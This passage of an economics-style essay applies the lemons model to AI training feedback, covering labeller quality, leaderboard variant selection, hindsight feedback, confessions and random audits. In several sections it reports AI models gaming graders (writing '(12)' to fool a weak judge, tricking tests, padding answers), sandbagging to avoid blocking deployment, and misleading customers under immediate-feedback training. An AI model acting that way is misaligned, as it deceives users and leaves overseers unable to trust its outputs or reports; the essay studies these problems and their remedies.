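In 2010 the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis applied Akerlof's model to Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where companies pay anonymous workers to do small tasks. Giberson (2011) summarises the argument in *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail*. Workers had no public reputation, so employers couldn't tell good ones from bad and paid them all for average work. That was too little to keep the good workers, and as they left, the average quality of work fell.

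Suppose a careful label costs the labeller 2 in time and effort and is worth 3 to the buyer, while a careless one costs 0.25 and is worth 0.5. If half the labels are careful, the average label is worth 1.75, and the buyer won't offer more. Careful labellers would lose at least 0.25 on every label, so they leave. The buyer then gets only careless labels and pays at most 0.5 for each. If at least 60% of the labels had been careful, the average label would have been worth at least 2, and the buyer could have paid enough to keep everyone.

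Good workers don't have to leave the site, though. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?*, argues that established employers test workers, keep private records and pay the good ones more. If ordinary workers earn $1 an hour and are each right 80% of the time, an employer needs 13 of them, at a cost of $13, to get a majority vote that is right 99% of the time. An employer who already knows a worker who is right 99% of the time can pay that person $4 instead. A new employer who offers $4 attracts both kinds of worker, can't tell them apart and has to hire 13 for $52. On this account, good workers leave the open pool for employers who know them. The wages are invented, and the argument doesn't measure how many workers moved.

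Mechanical Turk met several of Akerlof's conditions, since workers knew their own quality, could leave, and were paid much the same whether they were good or bad. But Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, attribute poor work partly to employers' power. In their data from August 2014, 10% of employers posted about 98–99% of the tasks. Employers set the wages and could reject work without giving a reason, and the site didn't tell workers how often an employer had done so. Kingsley and colleagues argue that workers and tasks were badly matched as a result.

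They also cite research in which higher pay didn't lead to better work. This fits poorly with the lemons model, in which a high enough price brings the good workers back. It is less surprising if each labeller can choose how carefully to work. In the example above, a labeller who switches from careful to careless work saves 1.75 per label without losing any pay, whether the price is 0.5 or 3. Raising the flat price doesn't remove this incentive, which is a case of moral hazard.

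### Bad labels on the market

The evidence on preference labels themselves is patchy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Some of that noise may come from carelessness, but labellers also get tired, lack expertise or honestly disagree about which answer is better.

Labellers who secretly let an AI model do the work are closer to Akerlof's sellers, because they know the buyer isn't getting a human judgement. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies that manage the more than 10,000 contractors audit their work for such shortcuts. The firings don't show how common the practice is.

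Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related fields, 44% of whom had noticed AI use in data they had collected from crowdworkers. The survey concerned written answers, where an unusual style can reveal AI use, but a click on one of two answers has no style to check. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, therefore compare labellers with one another. Two people who both read the answers should agree more often than an AI model's labels for the same pairs would predict, while two who copied those labels should show no extra agreement. Extra agreement is evidence of human judgement, though not necessarily good judgement, because it could also come from a shared human bias.

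Companies that sell training data can also know more about it than their customers do. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, describes AI developers that tested how much purchased data improved their models, found the data disorganised and blacklisted the vendors. It also repeats claims that some vendors sold synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. Much of this trade is in tasks, simulated workplaces and automatic checkers for reinforcement learning rather than preference labels.

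In these cases the bad suppliers leave, because buyers eventually catch them. The market isn't shrinking either. Investors valued Mercor, an American vendor, at $10 billion in October 2025, and by August 2026 it was reportedly discussing a valuation of $20 billion. There is good evidence that bad labels and data are being sold, but I know of none that careful labellers are leaving because buyers pay only for average quality.

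If some careful labellers left and people who click at random replaced them, training would still favour the outputs that the remaining careful labellers prefer, but less strongly. The ranking of outputs can reverse if careless labellers share a habit, such as picking the longer answer or copying the same AI model.

### Hidden checks and bonuses

Employers can mix questions with known answers into labellers' work and pay a bonus to those who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat this as a moral hazard problem, in which labellers decide how much care to take and the employer sees only their results on those questions.

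Labellers may then take just enough care to pass. Suppose there are 100 check questions, each with two options, and the pass mark is 80. A labeller who is right 99% of the time when working carefully could guess at random on a quarter of all pairs, average about 87% on the checks, and still pass about 98% of the time. A higher pass mark would discourage this, but some careful labellers would then lose their bonus through bad luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that adding check questions makes the outcome reliable much more slowly when labellers adapt in this way than when their effort is fixed.

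*How Humans Help LLMs* compares an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. For each, it calculates how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe the labeller's care directly. Under its formulas, increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts this shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus.

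Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested check questions on 90 labellers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Some checks were realistic pairs of answers for which a reward model predicted the winner with very high confidence. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Labellers who passed every check were more accurate on the remaining pairs than other labellers, and the gap was larger with the realistic checks. This suggests that realistic checks are better at finding careful labellers, but it doesn't establish that a bonus makes people more careful.

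Such checks also reveal little about hidden quality. When a reward model scores one answer far above the other, the difference is often easy to see, so a labeller could pass without ever verifying a fact.

### Labellers who want to steer the model

A labeller may also judge outputs carefully and then lie about which one they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who care how the trained model behaves and misreport their preferences to influence it. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting.

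Suppose five labellers want a trait to have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the reward, and the developer uses the average, 3. If the last labeller reports 100 instead of 5, the average rises to 22, while the median stays at 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that combines medians with cautious estimates of each labeller's preferences. They show that it is approximately strategyproof under certain assumptions, including that the possible policies can vary each relevant feature independently.

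Without such assumptions, one strategic labeller can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. But any fully strategyproof method can also do badly, achieving at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, where k is the number of labellers.

These labellers have private knowledge of their own wishes, not of the quality of something they sell. They also have reason to stay, because leaving would end their influence. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show that real labellers behave this way, so it isn't evidence that good labellers leave or that bad ones are present.

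### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers have a clearer choice about what to show. Before releasing a model, they can enter several variants in Chatbot Arena under code names, see how users vote and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models.

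The highest score among several variants reflects luck as well as quality. If 27 identical variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

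LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical models' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the higher score still benefits from that noise. LMArena's stronger point is that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. In the example with 27 variants, it would fall from 20 points to 10 once the published model had collected as many new votes as it had during testing. LMArena estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

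The two sides also disagree about a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique, attributes those gains to the assumed spread of scores and reports negligible differences in a simulation of 50 identical variants. If the variants do differ, though, new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the one that voters like best.

LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. But these are the models voters like best, and voters miss some errors and reward some features of style. Choosing among variants by votes is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, so it improves hidden quality only if variants with higher hidden quality also tend to win more votes.

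LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first replies ignored how unpublished losing scores encourage developers to game the ranking.

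Like Akerlof's car owner, the developer has private knowledge and can choose what to withhold. But the owner withholds the best cars, while the developer withholds the variants with the worst scores. Leaderboard readers are misled if they treat the published score as the result of a single fair test, whereas Akerlof's buyers allow for the selection. The evidence shows that developers publish selectively, but there is no sign that good models leave.

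### Buyers choosing among AI systems

An experiment can measure whether people allow for hidden lemons. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave 330 participants 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each one, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Participants earned money for correct answers, and the researchers expected them to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

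Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. A last group, for whom nine in ten systems were lemons, also saw a data quality rating that identified every lemon. The table shows how often delegation would succeed, calculated from these figures, and how often participants in the first two groups delegated.

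| Lemons among ten systems | Success, random choice | Success, choosing a high accuracy label | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Participants delegated less when lemons were common, but they adjusted far too little. With nine lemons in ten, they still delegated a third of their decisions, although they would usually have done better deciding alone. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three in ten and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of immediate feedback barely improved their estimates.

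The accuracy label didn't make people delegate significantly more or less, but it helped them choose better systems. Each correct answer paid 30 coins, and the label raised earnings per ten decisions by 36 coins with three lemons and by 24 with six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, which could have been chance. Even participants who could identify a good system with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions.

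As in Akerlof's market, buyers in this experiment couldn't recognise quality without labels, and all systems effectively cost the same. But the sellers were simulated and the price was fixed, so no good system could leave the market. The experiment tested whether buyers judged average quality correctly, and they mostly didn't.

Such mistakes could matter in a market where sellers can leave. In the earlier example, suppose 70% of labels are careful but buyers believe only 55% are. The average label is worth 2.25, which is enough to keep every labeller, but buyers would offer at most 1.88, so the careful labellers would leave.

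## Do the remedies for lemons markets work in training?

Autor argues that if the lemons problem is real, markets should already contain devices that partly solve it, and they do. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences, and later economists added signals and voluntary disclosure. Each lets sellers of good products get a higher price than sellers of lemons. An AI developer similarly needs a way to give sound outputs a higher reward than flawed ones that look just as good.

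### Guarantees and brand names

A guarantee moves the risk of a bad purchase from the buyer to the seller. In Autor's example with two kinds of car, buyers value a good car at $2,000 and a lemon at $1,000. If a seller promises to refund $1,000 if the car turns out to be a lemon, a buyer can safely pay $2,000. The owner of a good car never has to pay the refund, but the owner of a lemon does and is left with $1,000, the same as from an honest sale. If the refund is slightly larger, the owner of a lemon earns less by offering the guarantee than by selling honestly.

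A brand name discourages a seller from lowering quality because disappointed customers buy elsewhere next time. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect future prices to exceed their costs. If a restaurant earns $2 on a good meal and $5 on a bad one, serving a bad meal brings in an extra $3 once, but losing two later sales costs it $4. If the restaurant expected no profit on later sales, it would lose no money by driving customers away.

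A policy has no such stake, because it has nothing to compensate a user with, and ordinary training is not affected by what happens to the user after an evaluator has recorded a label. The developer does have a brand name to protect, which may be one reason OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update so quickly. That gives the developer a reason to want sound outputs, but it still has to find a reward that favours them.

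### Judging after the consequences

The nearest counterpart to a guarantee is to delay the evaluation until the evaluator knows what the AI's output led to. *RLHS* describes a way to do this without exposing anyone to real losses. A user talks to an AI assistant and makes a decision, a second model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator judges the conversation only after seeing the simulated outcome.

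An immediate rating reflects how well users expect their decision to turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one −1. An assistant that raises the customer's confidence in a product from 50% to 95% raises the customer's expected value from 0 to 0.9, even if the product is unsuitable. A hindsight rating uses an outcome from a world model, which predicts the results of decisions without seeing the conversation, so optimistic talk can't change the prediction.

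The researchers argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even when the world model is inaccurate. That seems right, but an inaccurate world model can still do harm. If it wrongly predicts that a product will suit the customer, training will favour recommending that product.

Researchers trained Llama models as shop assistants, restaurant guides and course advisers. A larger Llama model played the users, simulated the outcomes and supplied the preference labels, including 10,000 training pairs for each task. When the labels reflected immediate satisfaction, the shop assistant's ratings rose during training while the value of its customers' decisions fell below zero. Both rose when the larger model chose its labels after seeing the simulated outcomes.

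Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in these two ways. They rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether it met their requirement. In the table, a decision scores 1 if the person bought the cheapest suitable product, less if they bought a more expensive suitable one, 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought something unsuitable.

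| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. The benefit of hindsight feedback also carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, a Llama model scored 0.44 on average before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

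The researchers could easily give evaluators hindsight in the shop because a table recorded every product's features. No such table exists for a claim about a medieval trade route, so the quality of credence goods like this one stays hidden however long the evaluator waits. People who didn't buy anything got no further information, so their second ratings couldn't penalise an assistant that had talked them out of a suitable product. The researchers also acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

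Hindsight feedback lowers the reward for a misleading answer even if the model had no information that the answer was wrong, so unlike a guarantee, it doesn't rely on the seller's knowledge.

### Signals that are hard to fake

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can't tell whether an applicant will produce 1 unit or 2. In money and effort, y units of education cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A more productive applicant who gets 1.5 units is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without education. A less productive applicant would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't get the education. Education then identifies the more productive applicants, although it hasn't made anyone more productive.

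Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate the two groups. But if education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Signals can also be wasteful. If the groups are equally large and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.5, so in this example the signal leaves both groups worse off.

Signals in training have no monetary cost like tuition, so their reliability depends on whether the policy can produce them as easily for a flawed output as for a sound one. A confident tone is equally easy in both cases, because the policy can state an invented figure as flatly as a real one. Evaluators may still be right to trust confidence at first, if the base policy tends to be confident when it is correct. But training that rewards confidence makes it more common in correct and incorrect outputs alike, so it stops being informative.

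Wang and colleagues found a change of this kind in their experiments on unbacked reward. They removed the headings, lists and other formatting from a Qwen policy's answers and rescored them. After 100 training steps, the formatting was worth more under the gold reward than under the Qwen reward model used in training, but after 600 steps it was worth less. In 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal gold reward but very different scores from the training reward models, the higher-scoring answers tended to have more formatting, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of outside resources, all of which a policy can add to a flawed answer.

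References can also lose their value as a signal of quality. Suppose half of a policy's answers are sound, and references appear in 80% of the sound answers and 20% of the flawed ones. An answer with references is then sound 80% of the time, so rewarding references helps at first. Once the policy adds them to every answer, they no longer distinguish sound answers from flawed ones. They remain useful only if someone opens the sources and checks that they support the claims. Exact quotations are easier to check, because a program can search for the words in the source, as Chandna and colleagues did in their repaired reading experiment. But a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or out of context.

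Tests that a model writes for its own program are a weak signal too, since the model can choose tests that the program passes. Tests that someone else chose are harder for a wrong program to pass. A formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step, gives a stronger guarantee than education does in Spence's model. If the proof system is sound, a false statement has no valid proof, so the reader doesn't have to infer anything from how hard the proof was to produce.

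Spence notes that people who get an education needn't think of themselves as signalling, because they only have to respond to wages and costs. Likewise, a signal can work in training even if the model has no information about which of its outputs are sound.

### Disclosure and confessions

Sellers who can prove their quality cheaply don't need a costly signal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and a paper by Paul Milgrom from the same year are the usual references for the argument that such sellers will disclose what they know.

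Autor illustrates it with paintings that sellers value at anything from $0 to $100,000 and buyers value 50% more. If sellers can't prove what their paintings are worth, this market collapses just as the car market does. If they can get free, trustworthy appraisals, owners of better-than-average paintings get one. Buyers then conclude that an unappraised painting comes from the worse half, where the average is worth $37,500 to them, so the owners of the better paintings in that half get appraisals too. This continues until only the worst painting has no appraisal. If an appraisal costs $5,000, it is worth paying for only if the owner values the painting at $10,000 or more, and the rest don't sell.

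Disclosure works only if buyers can verify sellers' claims and treat silence as a bad sign. They have reason to distrust silence only if the seller probably knows the quality. For example, if some owners can't find out what their paintings are worth, an owner who knows his is worth little can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Language models often lack information about their own mistakes, so a model that mentions no flaw in its answer isn't necessarily hiding one.

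OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method that lets a model disclose bad news without lowering the reward for its answer, whereas the owner of a good painting discloses good news to get a higher price. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

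In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why training a model to confess might favour the truth even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose that on a hard programming task the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a proper solution and a 50% chance of tricking them, so training favours the trick. Suppose a false confession would also fool its judge half the time. An honest confession can show exactly how the trick worked, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, training favours confessing honestly, even though it still favours cheating on the task.

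OpenAI tested this with a writing task in which sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. It deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, and the judge missed more of the failures as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate over the same period, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

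In a range of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it had broken an instruction in a quarter of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 18% of those.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the biggest change was that it more often plainly admitted the failure instead of reporting that it was unsure. The model could have become more thorough as much as more honest. Full admissions became rarer in one test, where the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would have prevented its deployment. It often admitted the wrong answers without giving the reason.

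Most of the failures the model didn't confess came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake it hadn't recognised. Confessions therefore depend on the seller knowing what is wrong, which is the least secure part of the lemons analogy for language models. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

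Subtle faults could even reverse the incentive to confess. If a judge would find a hidden fault 1% of the time but misunderstand an honest account of it 5% of the time, a confession that left the fault out would score better. Confessions also don't improve the answers by themselves. A developer who used them to lower the reward for flawed answers would penalize confessing, which would undermine the reason to expect honesty.

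### Critics, tests and proofs

Inspection doesn't require the seller to know or admit anything. In the 1960s, according to a newspaper report that Akerlof cites, quality control covered about 85% of India's exports. Licensing is a check on the seller instead of each product, as with doctors and barbers. Testing a model before release is similar, because it gives evidence about the model as a whole but doesn't establish whether a particular answer is sound.

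One way to inspect outputs during training is to give evaluators an AI critic. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a model's written criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. With a criticism, evaluators can check a specific point, such as whether the third paragraph contradicts the source, instead of searching the whole output for flaws.

In the earlier example, a correct answer won 56% of comparisons when one in four evaluators noticed the false claim in the other answer and the rest chose at random. If a critic helped three in four notice it, the correct answer would win 67%, and its lead in learned reward would rise from 0.23 points to 0.72. Preference training could use these labels without any other change.

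A critic can also mislead. If a developer trains it to produce criticisms that evaluators find convincing, the training can reward plausible but false objections, just as it can reward plausible but false answers from the policy. A sound answer could then lose its reward. A critic built from the same language model as the policy may make the same mistakes, and it may fail to report problems that it can detect, as the summary models seemed to do.

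Automatic checks avoid the problem of persuasion because the result depends only on whether the program runs. They reveal more when they cover more cases. Suppose a wrong program has a 10% chance of failing any given test, independently of the others. It would pass a set of two tests 81% of the time, but a set of 34 only about 3% of the time. This would help explain why, in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, correctness rose only when the reward used the full sets of tests.

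Even a full set of tests covers only what its author thought of. A program can pass them all and still be slow, insecure or impossible to maintain. A formal proof covers every case of the theorem it proves, but somebody has to check that the theorem expresses what the user wanted. If the user needed a program that removes duplicates from a list, a proof that it sorts any list correctly doesn't show that it meets that need. Claims in advice or historical explanation often have no agreed formal statement to prove.

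### Random audits

Developers could run an expensive check on only a sample of outputs. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen policy against a small Qwen reward model. Each output received the reward model's score unless it was checked. Checked outputs received their gold reward, minus a penalty proportional to how far the reward model had overrated them beyond a set tolerance.

The researchers kept the expected fine constant while varying how often they audited outputs. In one version, they audited 2% of outputs, and an audited output one unit above the tolerance lost 50 units. In another, they audited 20%, and the same output lost 5 units if audited, so the average loss was one unit in both versions. The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime predicts equal deterrence when the expected fine is the same. The win rates below show how often AI judges preferred the final policy's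 answers to those from before this training.

| Training reward | Share audited | Fine per unit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Gold reward for every output | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |
| Reward model with a length penalty | 0% | – | 60.4% |
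| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | – | 61.4% |

Across the three versions with the same expected fine, the win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%. Rare, severe audits halved the unbacked share of the reward, from 41% to 20%, but the judges hardly noticed any improvement in the answers.

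Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to variance in the training signal. At the start, about a tenth of the 512 outputs in each training step exceeded the tolerance, so rare audits would fine about one output per step and frequent audits about ten. Training compares an output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. The largest shortfall in reward was 28.7 units with rare audits, 7.5 with frequent audits and 1.3 with no audits. A few heavily fined outputs therefore dominated each update, and the update discouraged everything in them, including any good parts.

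In Becker's model of crime, people can weigh the odds of a fine before they act. A policy shaped only by past rewards is affected by a penalty only when one of its outputs receives it, so how often penalties are applied matters more. Models that reason about their graders may be different. The ExploitGym agents, for example, held back answers because they expected a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

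More frequent audits also bring more gold reward into training, which could improve the policy even without deterrence. At a 5% audit rate, audits without fines raised the win rate by 1.4 points and audits with fines raised it by 4.3, so the fines seem to have mattered more than the added gold reward. But Wang and colleagues did not test audits without fines at 20%, where four times as much gold reward entered training, so it is unclear how much of the gain at that rate came from the fines.

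They also tried auditing only suspicious outputs, those that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a Llama reward model did. This produced a win rate of 73.1%, but the policy changed during training and the share of audited outputs drifted from the planned 5% to 8.2%. The gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. A small excess of outputs fell just below the audit threshold. The policy may have begun to learn the rule, but the difference from random audits could also have been chance.

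The two remedies that used no gold reward did worse than no audit. The length penalty cut the average answer from 420 tokens to 152. For Qwen policies, gold reward rose slightly with length, so the penalty probably removed useful content along with padding. Taking the lower score of two reward models lengthened the answers to 728 tokens. A second reward model helps only where it detects errors that the first one misses, and neither model could verify facts.

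An audit has the same limit. Even a human expert couldn't penalize flaws they couldn't find, however often the audits took place. In this experiment, the auditor was a pair of larger reward models and other AI models judged the results, so it doesn't show that audits make answers more truthful. The policy was also small, and larger ones might respond differently.

### Which remedies need a knowing seller

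Of these remedies, only confessions require the model to have information about its own flaws. Guarantees in a car market also rely on the owner's private knowledge, but hindsight feedback, their counterpart in training, does not. Signals, critics, tests and audits can work even if the model has no information about which of its outputs are flawed. Corrections with no obvious market counterpart, such as subtracting a penalty for agreement or modelling what evaluators believe, can too. These methods raise the reward of sound outputs relative to flawed ones, as the covariance rule requires.

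The most direct remedy in Akerlof's market, a subsidy, doesn't work in training. If a government added a large enough subsidy to the price of every used car, the owners of good cars would sell again. Adding the same bonus to the reward of every output would have no effect, just as a uniform discount has none.
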